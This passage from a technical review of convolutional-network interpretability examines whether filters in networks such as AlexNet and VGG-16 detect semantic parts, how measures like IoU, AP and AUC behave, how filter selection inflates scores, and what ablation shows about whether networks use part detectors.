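Gale and colleagues also examined filters that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Two VGG-16 filters with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses among their 100 strongest responses, while one GoogLeNet filter with an IoU of 0.11 had none. A random selection of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so even the filter with 45 is strongly associated with buses, though it is a poor detector. The IoU values were measured on Broden's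 images, so the different photographs may explain some of the disagreement between IoU and the bus counts.

The researchers conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends on how "object detector" is defined. One definition they consider reasonable requires that, at some threshold, a unit's hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. At that threshold, the unit's IoU is above one third, because $FP$ and $FN$ are both smaller than $TP$. Neither invented filter meets this definition, because the narrow one has too many misses and the broad one has too many false alarms.

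Gale and colleagues' conclusion about objects doesn't settle whether filters detect parts. A filter that responded to every wheel and nothing else would be a poor detector of cars, because it would also respond to buses and bicycles. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. These could include a wing pattern, but confirming that would require part annotations. Their evidence about the measures also applies to parts, because hits, misses and false alarms affect the scores in the same way whether the target is a butterfly or a wheel.

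### Adding and removing labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues fit 18 measures from earlier studies and standard statistics into a common framework. Each measure compares a unit's responses across inputs with the presence of the concept in those inputs. Evaluations differ in the measure, the source of the labels, the images used, and whether each input is a whole image, a pixel or a word.

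All 18 measures went through the two checks described earlier for ratings of strong responses, in which random images lose or gain the label. A good measure's score should fall in both checks, because lost labels create false responses and added labels create misses. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units. This must hold both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

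The table shows the results for real units. It uses "precision" and "recall" as for part detectors, the reverse of the paper's usage.

| Measure | Units whose score falls when labels are removed | Units whose score falls when labels are added | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among strong responses | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
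| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 52.8% | over 99.9% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| AP | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counted as half. The broad wheel filter has an AUC of 0.93, even though 70 per cent of its responses are wrong, because it does not respond to most of the 9,800 patches without a wheel.

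Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. Suppose a unit matches a concept perfectly and the concept is present in a share $\gamma$ of images. If the share of images labeled with the concept doubles, the unit misses the added images, so accuracy falls by $\gamma$. That is 10 percentage points for a concept in one image in ten, but only 0.01 points for a concept in one image in 10,000. IoU falls from 1 to $\gamma / 2\gamma = 0.5$ in both cases.

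AP is borderline because it fails for simulated units whose concept is present in half the images. Doubling the labels then puts the concept in nearly every image, and any ranking has an AP close to 1. Most parts are far too rare for this to matter. (The "AUPRC" that passes in the paper is a different score, which uses the labels to predict the unit's responses.)

A second comparison used units with a known correct label, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked correct unit-label pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 scored 0.81, AP 0.69 and precision among strong responses 0.67. The researchers caution that hidden units may behave differently.

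They recommend correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 or IoU, and advise against relying on any failing measure alone. They prefer correlation to cosine similarity because adding a constant to all of a unit's responses changes cosine similarity drastically. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a measure is good. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels units automatically, supplements the mean response with AUC and a correlation score because a high mean doesn't show whether a unit is specific.

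By these standards, AP and Network Dissection's IoU are sound measures of part detection, while the naming task and instance coverage each detect only one kind of error. Neither check tests the rule for matching a box to a part, so a poor rule would still make AP less meaningful.

### How rare parts affect the score

Even a sound measure can give different scores to filters that behave identically. If a part appears in a share $\pi$ of patches, and a filter responds to a share $h$ of its instances and a share $f$ of everything else, then

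$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

The broad filter has $h$ = 0.90 and $f$ = 420 / 9,800, or about 0.043. Changing only the frequency of wheels gives the following values.

| Share of patches with a wheel | Recall | AUC | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

A study that crops every image to a car will therefore report better wheel detectors than one that uses whole street scenes. Frequency also affects comparisons within a study. A horse has four legs and one tail, so a leg filter will tend to have a higher AP than a tail filter with the same $h$ and $f$.

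AUC avoids this dependence but can favour rare labels. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, chose the label with the highest AUC for each unit and found that these labels tended to be narrow. For one unit of a ResNet-18, a description covering three kinds of vehicle, which made up 0.3 per cent of the images, had an AUC of 0.96, while a broader description covering 1.6 per cent had an AUC of 0.82. They therefore let the user set a minimum frequency for labels.

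Scores for rare parts are also less stable. Suppose a filter detects 40 per cent of a part's instances in the long run. If the test images contain only 11 instances, the filter has about a one in four chance of detecting six or more and passing the 50 per cent coverage criterion. With 110 instances, the chance of passing is about 1 per cent.

### The best of hundreds of filters

Selecting the best filter makes this instability worse. Suppose no filter responds to a certain part, but each one's boxes cover any given instance with a probability of 20 per cent by luck. With 11 instances, a filter covers 2.2 on average, and has a probability $q$ of only 1.2 per cent of covering six or more. If the $m$ filters in a layer are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

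$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

Even if none of the 256 filters in AlexNet's layer 5 detects the part, the part has a 95 per cent probability of passing the coverage criterion. For the 96 filters in layer 1, the probability is 68 per cent, so comparing the best filters of two layers favours the layer with more filters. Real filters partly duplicate one another, which lowers these probabilities. With 110 instances, such a false pass would be practically impossible.

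The same thing happens with any score that varies by chance. If the chance scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 96 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 256 about 2.8. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched through thousands of filter sets for each part, which makes a high score by chance even more likely.

Choosing the best label for a filter creates the same problem in reverse. Bykov and colleagues note that the small IoU values common in this field could be due to chance, and they report a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test with each AUC. The p-value is the probability that the unit's activations would differ at least this much between images with and without the label if the label were unrelated to the unit. But the test assumes that the label was chosen in advance, and they choose from 1,473 ImageNet labels. If none were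 related to the unit, about seven would still have a p-value below 0.005 by chance. With enough images, even a weak association can have a very small p-value.

### Held-out images and shuffled labels

A held-out split, which uses some images for choosing and fitting and the rest for scoring, keeps selection from inflating the final score. In the example with 11 instances, the filter that covered six by chance would be expected to cover only 20 per cent of the instances in new images. All boxes from the same photograph must stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring boxes are not independent.

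*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) follows this principle for whole-image labels. It used 80 per cent of the images collected for each label to decide whether the label fitted a unit, and kept 20 per cent for a statistical test. For a part with 11 instances, a single split leaves too few in each set. Researchers could instead divide the images into several groups, hold out each group in turn and pool the results, although the estimate would remain uncertain.

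Shuffling the labels shows how high the best score can get by chance. Researchers reassign the part annotations at random, repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of the best filter, and record the best score. They do this a thousand times. In the example, the best of 256 filters would cover at least eight of the 11 instances in about 6 per cent of shuffles, and at least nine in 0.5 per cent. A score of six on the real annotations would therefore not be evidence that the filter detects the part, but a score of nine would be hard to attribute to chance.

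The result depends on how the researchers shuffle the part boxes. Moving the boxes to random places in each crop also removes the part's typical position. If each cow crop gets the head box of another cow, the shuffle keeps that typical position and breaks only the link to the image's content. This second shuffle gives a higher baseline, which a filter would have to exceed to show that its responses add information beyond position, so it usefully complements the position-only control. A held-out split can't separate part detection from typical position, since cow torsos are in the same predictable place in new images.

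### What a report of part emergence should state

Researchers who claim to have found a detector for a part should report the number of annotated instances, how common the part is in the test images, and the rule for counting a match. They should also report how many filters or sets of filters they chose from, and which images they used for choosing and for scoring. AP or IoU can serve as the main score, but precision and recall at a stated threshold show which kind of error the filter makes. The score should also be compared with a chance level from shuffled labels and, for cropped objects, with a chance level that preserves the part's typical position.

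A report on car wheels might state (the figures here are invented) that the researchers chose the best of 256 filters on half of the cars and tested it on 500 wheels in the other half. The filter found 60 per cent of these wheels, 55 per cent of its boxes were correct, and its AP was 45. The same procedure gave an AP of 3 with randomly placed annotations and 20 with annotations swapped between cars. Since swapping gave an AP of 20, the wheels' usual position accounts for less than half of the filter's AP.

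## How results change with layer, depth and training task

The count of 34 parts applies to the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet tuned for object detection. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the same box test on that network's other four layers and on five more networks. Network Dissection covers a wider range of architectures and training tasks. The networks in both studies date from 2012 to 2017, so the results describe that generation of networks.

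### The five layers of AlexNet

The scores below are means over the 105 parts for the AlexNet tuned for detection. The selected sets come from the genetic search.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Best single filter (mAP) | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Selected set (mAP) | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
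| Average number of filters in the set | 7 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 19 |
| All filters pooled (mAP) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

The score of the selected sets rises with each layer. Having more filters to choose from may explain some of the early rise, but layers 2 and 5 both have 256 filters, and the score still rises from 14.4 to 24.2 between them. When all the filters are pooled, with no selection, the score doubles between the same two layers.

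Combining filters also helps more in later layers. It adds 0.6 points in layer 1, 3.3 in layer 4 and 5.2 in layer 5, although the sets in layer 5 are smaller than those in layer 4. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that later filters specialise in the appearance of particular objects and parts. The aeroplane scores fit this explanation. From layer 4 to layer 5, the best single filter's score falls for all four listed aeroplane parts, including a drop from 34.0 to 29.3 for the body. But the selected set for the body improves from 43.2 to 46.3, and none of the other three sets gets worse. The filters in layer 5 seem to cover more aeroplanes together, even though each one covers fewer.

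Different parts reach their final scores at different depths.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Horse leg | 6.5 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Bottle body | 73.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Cow tail | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
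| Cat eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

By layer 2, AP for bicycle wheels has reached two thirds of its final value, but AP for people's heads has reached only 15 per cent. A layer 2 filter responds to a region 51 pixels wide, less than a quarter of the crop's width. That is probably enough to recognise a stretch of tyre and spokes, but not the arrangement of features that makes up a head. The score for bottle bodies starts high and changes little, as one would expect if it mostly reflects their predictable position in the crop.

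The cat eye is the clearest exception to the general trend, with an AP that peaks in layer 2 and falls by more than half by layer 4. An eye is a small, dark, round patch that a fairly simple filter can pick out. Later filters may respond to the eye together with the face around it. If so, their peaks would no longer mark each eye separately. The coarser grid of the later layers can't be the main reason for the drop, because responses are 16 pixels apart in layers 3, 4 and 5, and layer 3 still reaches 10.8.

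Only four of the 27 parts in the published table score higher in an earlier layer than in layer 5: cat eyes, cat tails, cow tails and bottle bodies. Letting each part use its best layer would not change how many of the 27 pass, because bottle bodies are far above the 30 per cent line in every layer and the other three never exceed 12 per cent.

### Small and large parts in VGG-16

Wang and colleagues also compared layers of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They scored the layers' visual concepts (clusters of response patterns) on car keypoints, using their lenient distance rule.

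| Car keypoint | AP, end of block 4 | AP, end of block 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Rear light | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Front | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Rear window | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Windscreen | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Side | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Headlight | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.47 |

They conclude that the fourth block suits small parts and the fifth suits large ones. Wheels, rear lights, windscreens and sides fit this rule, while the car's front and rear window score about the same in both blocks. The headlight is an exception, since it is small but scores higher in the fifth block. Merging clusters may explain much of this exception, because with 512 unmerged clusters the fourth block reaches 0.53 for headlights, almost as high as the fifth.

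A simple explanation for the rule is receptive field size. Calculated in the same way as AlexNet's, VGG-16's receptive fields are 44 pixels wide at the end of the third block, 100 at the end of the fourth and 212 at the end of the fifth. The crops are 224 pixels along their shorter side, so a 100-pixel field can take in a wheel and little else, while a 212-pixel field spans nearly the full height of the car. Concepts from the third block did worse than those from the fourth and fifth, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to a field too small to contain a whole part.

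The wide receptive field of the fifth block interferes less with detecting small parts than these widths suggest, because the pixels near its centre have the most influence. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the region that drove the response, the image patches for one concept looked more alike than the full patches did. Their distance rule also hides how coarse the fifth block's grid is. Positions in the grid are 32 pixels apart, so the nearest one is at most 23 pixels from the keypoint, well within the 56 pixels the rule allows.

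### Six networks in the same test

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared the last three convolutional layers of four AlexNets and the last layer in each of the top three blocks of two VGG-16 networks. The table gives the mAP of the selected sets.

| Network | First training | Later training | Layer or block 3 | Layer or block 4 | Layer or block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | PASCAL VOC detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
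| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | none | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Places scene recognition | none | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | PASCAL VOC detection | none | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | PASCAL VOC detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | none | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The tests used the same crops, parts and form of regressor for all six networks. If a part's typical position adds a similar amount to every network's score, that amount largely cancels out when comparing networks. The differences between rows are therefore easier to trust than the scores themselves. Small differences are still uncertain, because the researchers tested only one network of each kind and did not measure how much the score varies between training runs.

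### The effect of object boxes

Training an AlexNet for detection after it has learned to classify ImageNet photographs raises its layer 5 score from 23.2 to 24.2 and slightly lowers its scores in layers 3 and 4 (first two rows of the table). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that parts matter more for detection than for classification, especially near the output, where the network can use the filters' responses directly.

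The test conditions could account for some or all of that one-point difference. Unlike the ImageNet classifier, the tuned network had already trained on the photographs used for scoring, and on objects cropped and warped in the same way as the test crops. The comparison still shows that AlexNet hardly needs object boxes to learn its part detectors, because labels for whole photographs already produce a score of 23.2.

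Training on object boxes alone works much worse. The AlexNet trained from random weights only on PASCAL VOC scores 18.2 in layer 5, six points below the network first trained on ImageNet. It is also 4.6 points behind in layer 3 and 4.9 in layer 4. The researchers attribute the gap to PASCAL VOC being too small to train a network of this size.

This result also limits how much the familiar photographs can matter. The network trained from scratch had the same advantages in the test as the tuned one, yet it scored five points lower than the ImageNet classifier, which was trained without boxes. Training on a large, varied collection of labelled photographs evidently helped part detection more than training on a small collection with precise boxes.

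### The effect of scene labels

The AlexNet trained on scenes scores 18.1 in layer 5. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compare it with the network tuned for detection, which scores 6.1 points more. The ImageNet classifier is a better comparison because, like the scene network, it started from random weights and learned to assign one label to a whole photograph. It scores 5.1 points more than the scene network, and the amount of data can't explain the difference, since the scene network's training set, Places, has more photographs than ImageNet.

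The gap between the ImageNet network and the scene network roughly doubles over the last two layers, from 2.5 points in layer 3 to 3.9 in layer 4 and 5.1 in layer 5, because the ImageNet network's score keeps rising while the scene network's stays almost level. This fits the researchers' view that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them.

Training on Places instead of ImageNet changes the photographs as well as the task. ImageNet photographs usually concentrate on one object, much like the test crops, while Places photographs show whole rooms and streets in which each object is small. A filter trained on street scenes could detect small wheels well but miss a wheel that fills a third of a crop. The published comparison uses only one size of crop. Scoring both networks on objects of several sizes would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

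### Depth and detection training

The two architectures and two kinds of training form a simple grid. The scores are those of the last convolutional layer.

| | ImageNet only | ImageNet, then detection | Gain from detection training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23.2 | 24.2 | +1.0 |
| VGG-16 | 22.1 | 26.1 | +4.0 |
| VGG-16 minus AlexNet | −1.1 | +1.9 | |

VGG-16 trained for detection has the highest score of the six networks, 26.1. With ImageNet training alone, it scores slightly lower than AlexNet, even though it has 13 convolutional layers instead of five and the genetic search can choose from 512 filters instead of 256. Greater depth alone therefore doesn't explain the high score.

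Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that part emergence depends on how well a network performs, and that depth matters because better networks tend to be deeper. The results for the networks trained only on ImageNet are hard to reconcile with this. VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than AlexNet, so it should also have the higher part score, but it does not. The grid shows that detection training improved VGG-16's filters four times as much as AlexNet's, though the experiment doesn't show why.

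The third block of VGG-16 scores 12.9, compared with 19.1 for the third layer of AlexNet. The researchers point out that VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers above this block, while AlexNet has only two above its third layer, so VGG-16 can develop part filters later. Layers with the same number are also hard to compare because their receptive fields differ so much in width. The scores of the two detection-tuned networks are much closer when their layers are paired by receptive field.

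| AlexNet layer | Receptive field (pixels) | mAP | VGG-16 block | Receptive field (pixels) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 14.4 | 3 | 40 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 19.1 | 4 | 92 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 163 | 24.2 | 5 | 196 | 26.1 |

The top row is especially informative because both layers have 256 filters. The VGG-16 layer is the seventh convolutional layer and the AlexNet layer is the second, yet the five additional layers bring no gain. How much of the image a filter can respond to seems to matter more than the number of layers below it, although three pairs of layers are too few to establish a general rule.

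### Why Network Dissection ranks the networks differently

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last convolutional layer of each network and counted its unique detectors. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. The box test appears to disagree with these results, because in it scene training lowers the score and the deeper network does not always score higher.

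Most of the disagreement about scene-trained networks disappears when part detectors are counted separately from object detectors. Network Dissection's ranking counts labels of every type, and in scene-trained networks many more of those labels are for objects than for parts.

| Scene-trained network | What the numbers count | Objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | filters, by human description | 109 | 13 |
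| AlexNet, layer 4 | filters, by human description | 127 | 17 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | filters, by human description | 114 | 16 |
| VGG-16, first layer of block 5 | different labels | 28 | 25 |
| VGG-16, last layer of block 5 | different labels | 51 | 22 |

The AlexNet figures come from the human check of Network Dissection. The VGG-16 figures come from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which examined a network trained on 365 kinds of scene. Between the first and last layers of that network's fifth block, the number of object labels nearly doubles, while the number of part labels falls from 25 to 22.

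A difference of three labels in a single network is weak evidence that the number of part detectors peaks before the last layer. In AlexNet, the share of filters that people described as parts rises with each layer, from 3 per cent in layer 3 to 6 per cent in layer 5. The scores in the box test also rise.

The part counts for VGG-16 are also generous. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model instead of human masks, and its mean IoU on parts was only 28.8 per cent. To find more filters that respond to pieces of objects, they also split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part. With 335 object classes, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels. A filter that matches the top half of a bed therefore counts as a part detector, although few people would call that half a semantic part.

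The box test results also match the 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in which the ImageNet network had more part filters and the Places network had more object filters. Scene training can therefore increase the total number of detectors while reducing the number of part detectors. A kitchen is easier to recognise from a cooker and a sink than from a handle, but telling dog breeds apart may well depend on ears and muzzles.

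The test images may widen the disagreement further. The box test uses close crops, which resemble ImageNet photographs, whereas many of Broden's images show whole scenes, like Places photographs. Each test therefore gives an advantage to the network trained on photographs more like the test's images.

### How layer width affects the count

Ranking architectures raises a different problem because their layers differ in width as well as depth. A layer with more filters has more chances to match a new label, and ResNet-152 has 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer, eight times as many as AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of filters, VGG-16 came first.

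To test width directly, they also removed the fully connected layers from a scene-trained AlexNet, widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters, and connected each filter's average response to the scene labels. The wider network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's. Widening the earlier layers, except the first, also increased the number of detectors in those layers.

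Width alone can thus increase the number of labels without making the network deeper or more accurate, but widening the last layer to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that further concepts wouldn't help it recognise scenes.

The box test is less sensitive to this because it averages the scores of a fixed list of 105 parts. A wider layer still offers more filters to choose from, but a new filter for lamps or mountains can't raise the score. This may be another reason VGG-16 does well in Network Dissection but doesn't beat AlexNet on parts when both are trained only on ImageNet.

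### Learning without human labels

Zhou and colleagues examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks whose answers come from the data itself. These tasks included restoring colour to grey photographs, reordering shuffled pieces of an image, and predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. All but one of the networks used the AlexNet architecture.

These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and far fewer detectors in total than AlexNets trained on large labelled collections. The training task influenced which detectors appeared. The network trained on sound developed some part and object detectors, perhaps because people and cars are common sources of sound. The networks that solved puzzles or restored colours had detectors for people's heads. The network that took grey photographs as input had almost no colour detectors.

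Training on captions can produce detectors, as training on class labels does. Many object detectors emerged when Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to supply the visual input for written captions. Captions usually mention objects, so this is consistent with the idea that the training task determines what the filters detect.

Bau and colleagues also tested a network that generates images. It learned from 2.2 million unlabelled photographs of kitchens to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic new picture. In its fifth layer, 41 filters matched parts and 19 matched whole objects, the opposite of the balance in the scene classifier. Parts might be more common because the network has to place them to draw an object, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair.

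The generator is only loosely comparable with the classifiers, because its filters respond before the picture exists and so can't detect anything in it. Its pictures show only kitchens, and its part labels include the same box halves as VGG-16's. The layer with the most object and part labels was in the middle of the generator, whereas the classifier had the most object labels in its last convolutional layer.

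### Batch normalisation, dropout and training time

Zhou and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene and changed one training condition at a time. They report the effects on detectors in general, or on object and texture detectors, but give no separate figures for part detectors.

| Change | Scene accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None, three repeats with new random weights | about 50.0% | similar numbers each time |
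| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | substantially fewer |

The three repeats suggest that chance differences between training runs are small, which helps in judging the other results. Dropout sets randomly chosen responses to zero during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Removing dropout reduced accuracy only slightly but changed the mix of detectors.

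Batch normalisation rescales each filter's responses during training to a standard mean and spread. The network trained with it was the most accurate in the comparison but had the fewest detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that evening out the scale of the responses lets the network mix its filters more freely, with an effect similar to randomly rotating a layer. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 also use batch normalisation yet have more unique detectors than the other architectures, so other features of a network can outweigh its effect.

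Training time is the only condition for which the researchers mention parts specifically. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or 2.6 million images. This is roughly one pass through the training set and about 3 per cent of the full run of 300,000 steps. Part detectors did not begin as texture detectors, and the researchers found no general shift from one type of concept to another. Individual filters did change labels, though. Two first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other aeroplanes.

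Filters also change when a trained network learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, and 139 of the 256 filters in layer 5 kept their labels. Of the 117 that changed, 47 still responded to similar shapes, 31 to similar textures and 18 to similar colours. One filter switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. When they retrained the scene network on ImageNet, 135 of the 256 filters kept their labels.

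If more than half the labels stay the same when the training task changes from objects to scenes, tuning an ImageNet network to detect objects probably changes even fewer. That would fit AlexNet's one-point gain in part score, but it makes VGG-16's four-point gain harder to explain.

### Layers in a recent transformer

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a newer network, the self-supervised transformer DINOv2. They compared the features with ImageNet's class hierarchy rather than part annotations and, as in their other study of DINOv2, used one vector per image.

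In the early layers, this vector contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each responded to every class in a natural group, such as whales or warships.

The later layers of DINOv2 thus have more features for meaningful categories, as the later layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 do for objects. But these categories are groups of whole objects, so the experiment can't show at what depth the network begins to distinguish a whale's fin from the rest of its body.

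## Whether the network uses its part detectors

A filter can respond to every wheel in a collection of photographs and still make no difference to whether the network recognises a car. Later layers may give its responses very small weights, or other filters may supply the same evidence. Box scores, pixel overlap and the names people give filters can't show whether the network uses a filter, because they compare its responses only with what is in the image. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching the filter off and measuring how the network's output changes.

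### The ablation score

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each of the 256 layer 5 filters in the AlexNet tuned for object detection. Let $s_i$ be the score that the network gives to the correct class for image $i$, and $s_i^{\,j}$ the score for the same image when every value in the feature map of filter $j$ is zero. The ablation score is the average drop over the set $I$ of all images of the class:

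$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \big(s_i - s_i^{\,j}\big)$$

A filter counts as discriminative for the class if $\delta_j > 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the 256 ablation scores. If $\sigma$ were half a point for cars, ablating a filter would have to lower the average car score by more than one point for the filter to count.

Seven filters pass this test for cars, and the average over the 16 classes is nine. These counts alone are a poor measure of how concentrated the evidence for a class is, because the threshold adapts to each class. Even if the 256 scores were normally distributed noise around zero, about six would exceed two standard deviations.

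Switching off whole groups of filters is more informative.

| Filters switched off | Average drop in class score | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.2 |
| Discriminative filters (about 9) | 48.6 | 20.6 |
| All other filters (about 247) | 28.8 | 40.4 |

The drop averages 5.4 points per discriminative filter and about 0.1 per other filter. The two groups' drops add up to 77.4, more than the original score, so they can't be treated as separate shares of it. If the score is a probability in per cent, as its size suggests, part of each group's contribution must depend on the other group being active. The researchers also selected the discriminative filters on the same images they used to measure the joint effect, so the 48.6-point drop is probably somewhat too high for new images.

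In total, 105 filters are discriminative for at least one of the 16 classes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that classes share few of these filters. But drawing nine filters at random for each class would give about 112 different ones, so the classes share about as many as expected by chance.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the filter's responses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared two replacement values in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Holding the feature maps at their average values did more damage than holding them at zero. This is probably because a filter with a ReLU often outputs zero when its pattern is absent, while hardly any real image produces an average response at every position.

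### How many discriminative filters respond to parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked up the discriminative filters in the results of their naming task. On average, 40 per cent of them respond to a semantic part of the class in question, compared with 7 per cent of all filters. Another 30 per cent respond to something else, mostly pieces of a part or several parts together, and 4 per cent respond to background. Annotators found no common concept for 18 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of all filters.

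The discriminative filters for bicycles respond to wheels, and some of them only to a section of the wheel, such as the bottom. For cats, most respond to parts of the head. For horses, they respond mainly to the body and legs, and very few to the head. The filters for cars respond to parts all over the vehicle.

Each class has about 18 part filters on average, and about four of these, or one in five, are discriminative. Among the other 238 filters, about five, or one in 44, are discriminative. A part filter is therefore roughly nine times as likely as any other filter to be discriminative. But about 14 of the 18 part filters fall below the threshold, so a filter that responds to a part usually has little effect on the class score by itself.

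Because of this overlap, looking only at striking filters could easily mislead someone about the whole layer. Of the filters with the greatest influence on "bicycle" or "cat", four in ten show a part and most of the rest show something recognisable, but the layer as a whole doesn't look like this. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier work based on inspecting pictures gave an impression of stronger emergence of part detectors. The explanation doesn't fit Zeiler and Fergus very well, because they selected the images but displayed a random subset of filters.

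An ablation score also can't show which of a filter's responses the class score depends on. Suppose annotators named a filter "head" for cows, but it also responds weakly to grass. Zeroing the feature map removes both responses, and losing either could lower the cow score. A researcher could separate the two effects by zeroing only the positions on the head, then only the positions elsewhere, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues always zeroed the whole map.

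### Blacking out the parts

The converse test leaves the filters alone and removes the part from the image. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set all the pixels inside a part's PASCAL-Part mask to zero and recorded how much the score of the object class fell. They did this for each of the 105 parts, using the images that contain it. They had already subtracted the average image, so zero corresponds to an average colour, and first-layer filters have nothing to respond to inside the blank region.

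The most important parts differ between classes, even similar ones:

- For cars, the door and the wheel matter most. For buses the window does, and the wheels matter little.
- For bicycles, the wheel is the only discriminative part.
- The torso is important for horses and cows, but less so for cats and dogs.
- For cats the head is very important, and for birds the wing.

The researchers suggest that parts matter more when they are visible in most photographs of a class. In PASCAL photographs, the wheels of buses are often hidden, and cats and dogs are often shown in close-ups without the body. Since the test uses only images that contain the part, this effect would have to come from the training images. The researchers also suggest that parts matter more when they look alike across the class, which would explain why the torso counts for more in horses than in dogs, whose breeds vary widely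 in shape and size.

The main problem with the test, as the researchers point out, is that the outline of the part remains visible. A blank patch in place of a wheel is still round, and a network could recognise a bicycle from two round patches in the right positions. The drop in score may therefore understate how much the wheel matters. It could also overstate it, because a blank patch with sharp edges is unlike anything in the training photographs and could lower the score even if the network did not use the part underneath. Blanking out a patch of the same shape elsewhere on the object would show roughly how large this second effect is.

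The two tests agree for several classes. The most discriminative filters for bicycles respond to the wheel and those for cats to the head, and removing these parts also does the most damage. Both parts have an AP of around 60 in the box test. The door is one of the two most important parts of a car, but the selected filters detect it with an AP of only 24, below the 30 per cent line.

### Importance, size and average precision

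Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that discriminative parts emerge much more than other parts. Across the 105 parts, they found a correlation of 0.65 between a part's AP in layer 5 and the drop in class score when that part is blacked out. They regard this as the first quantitative support for what researchers had generally assumed.

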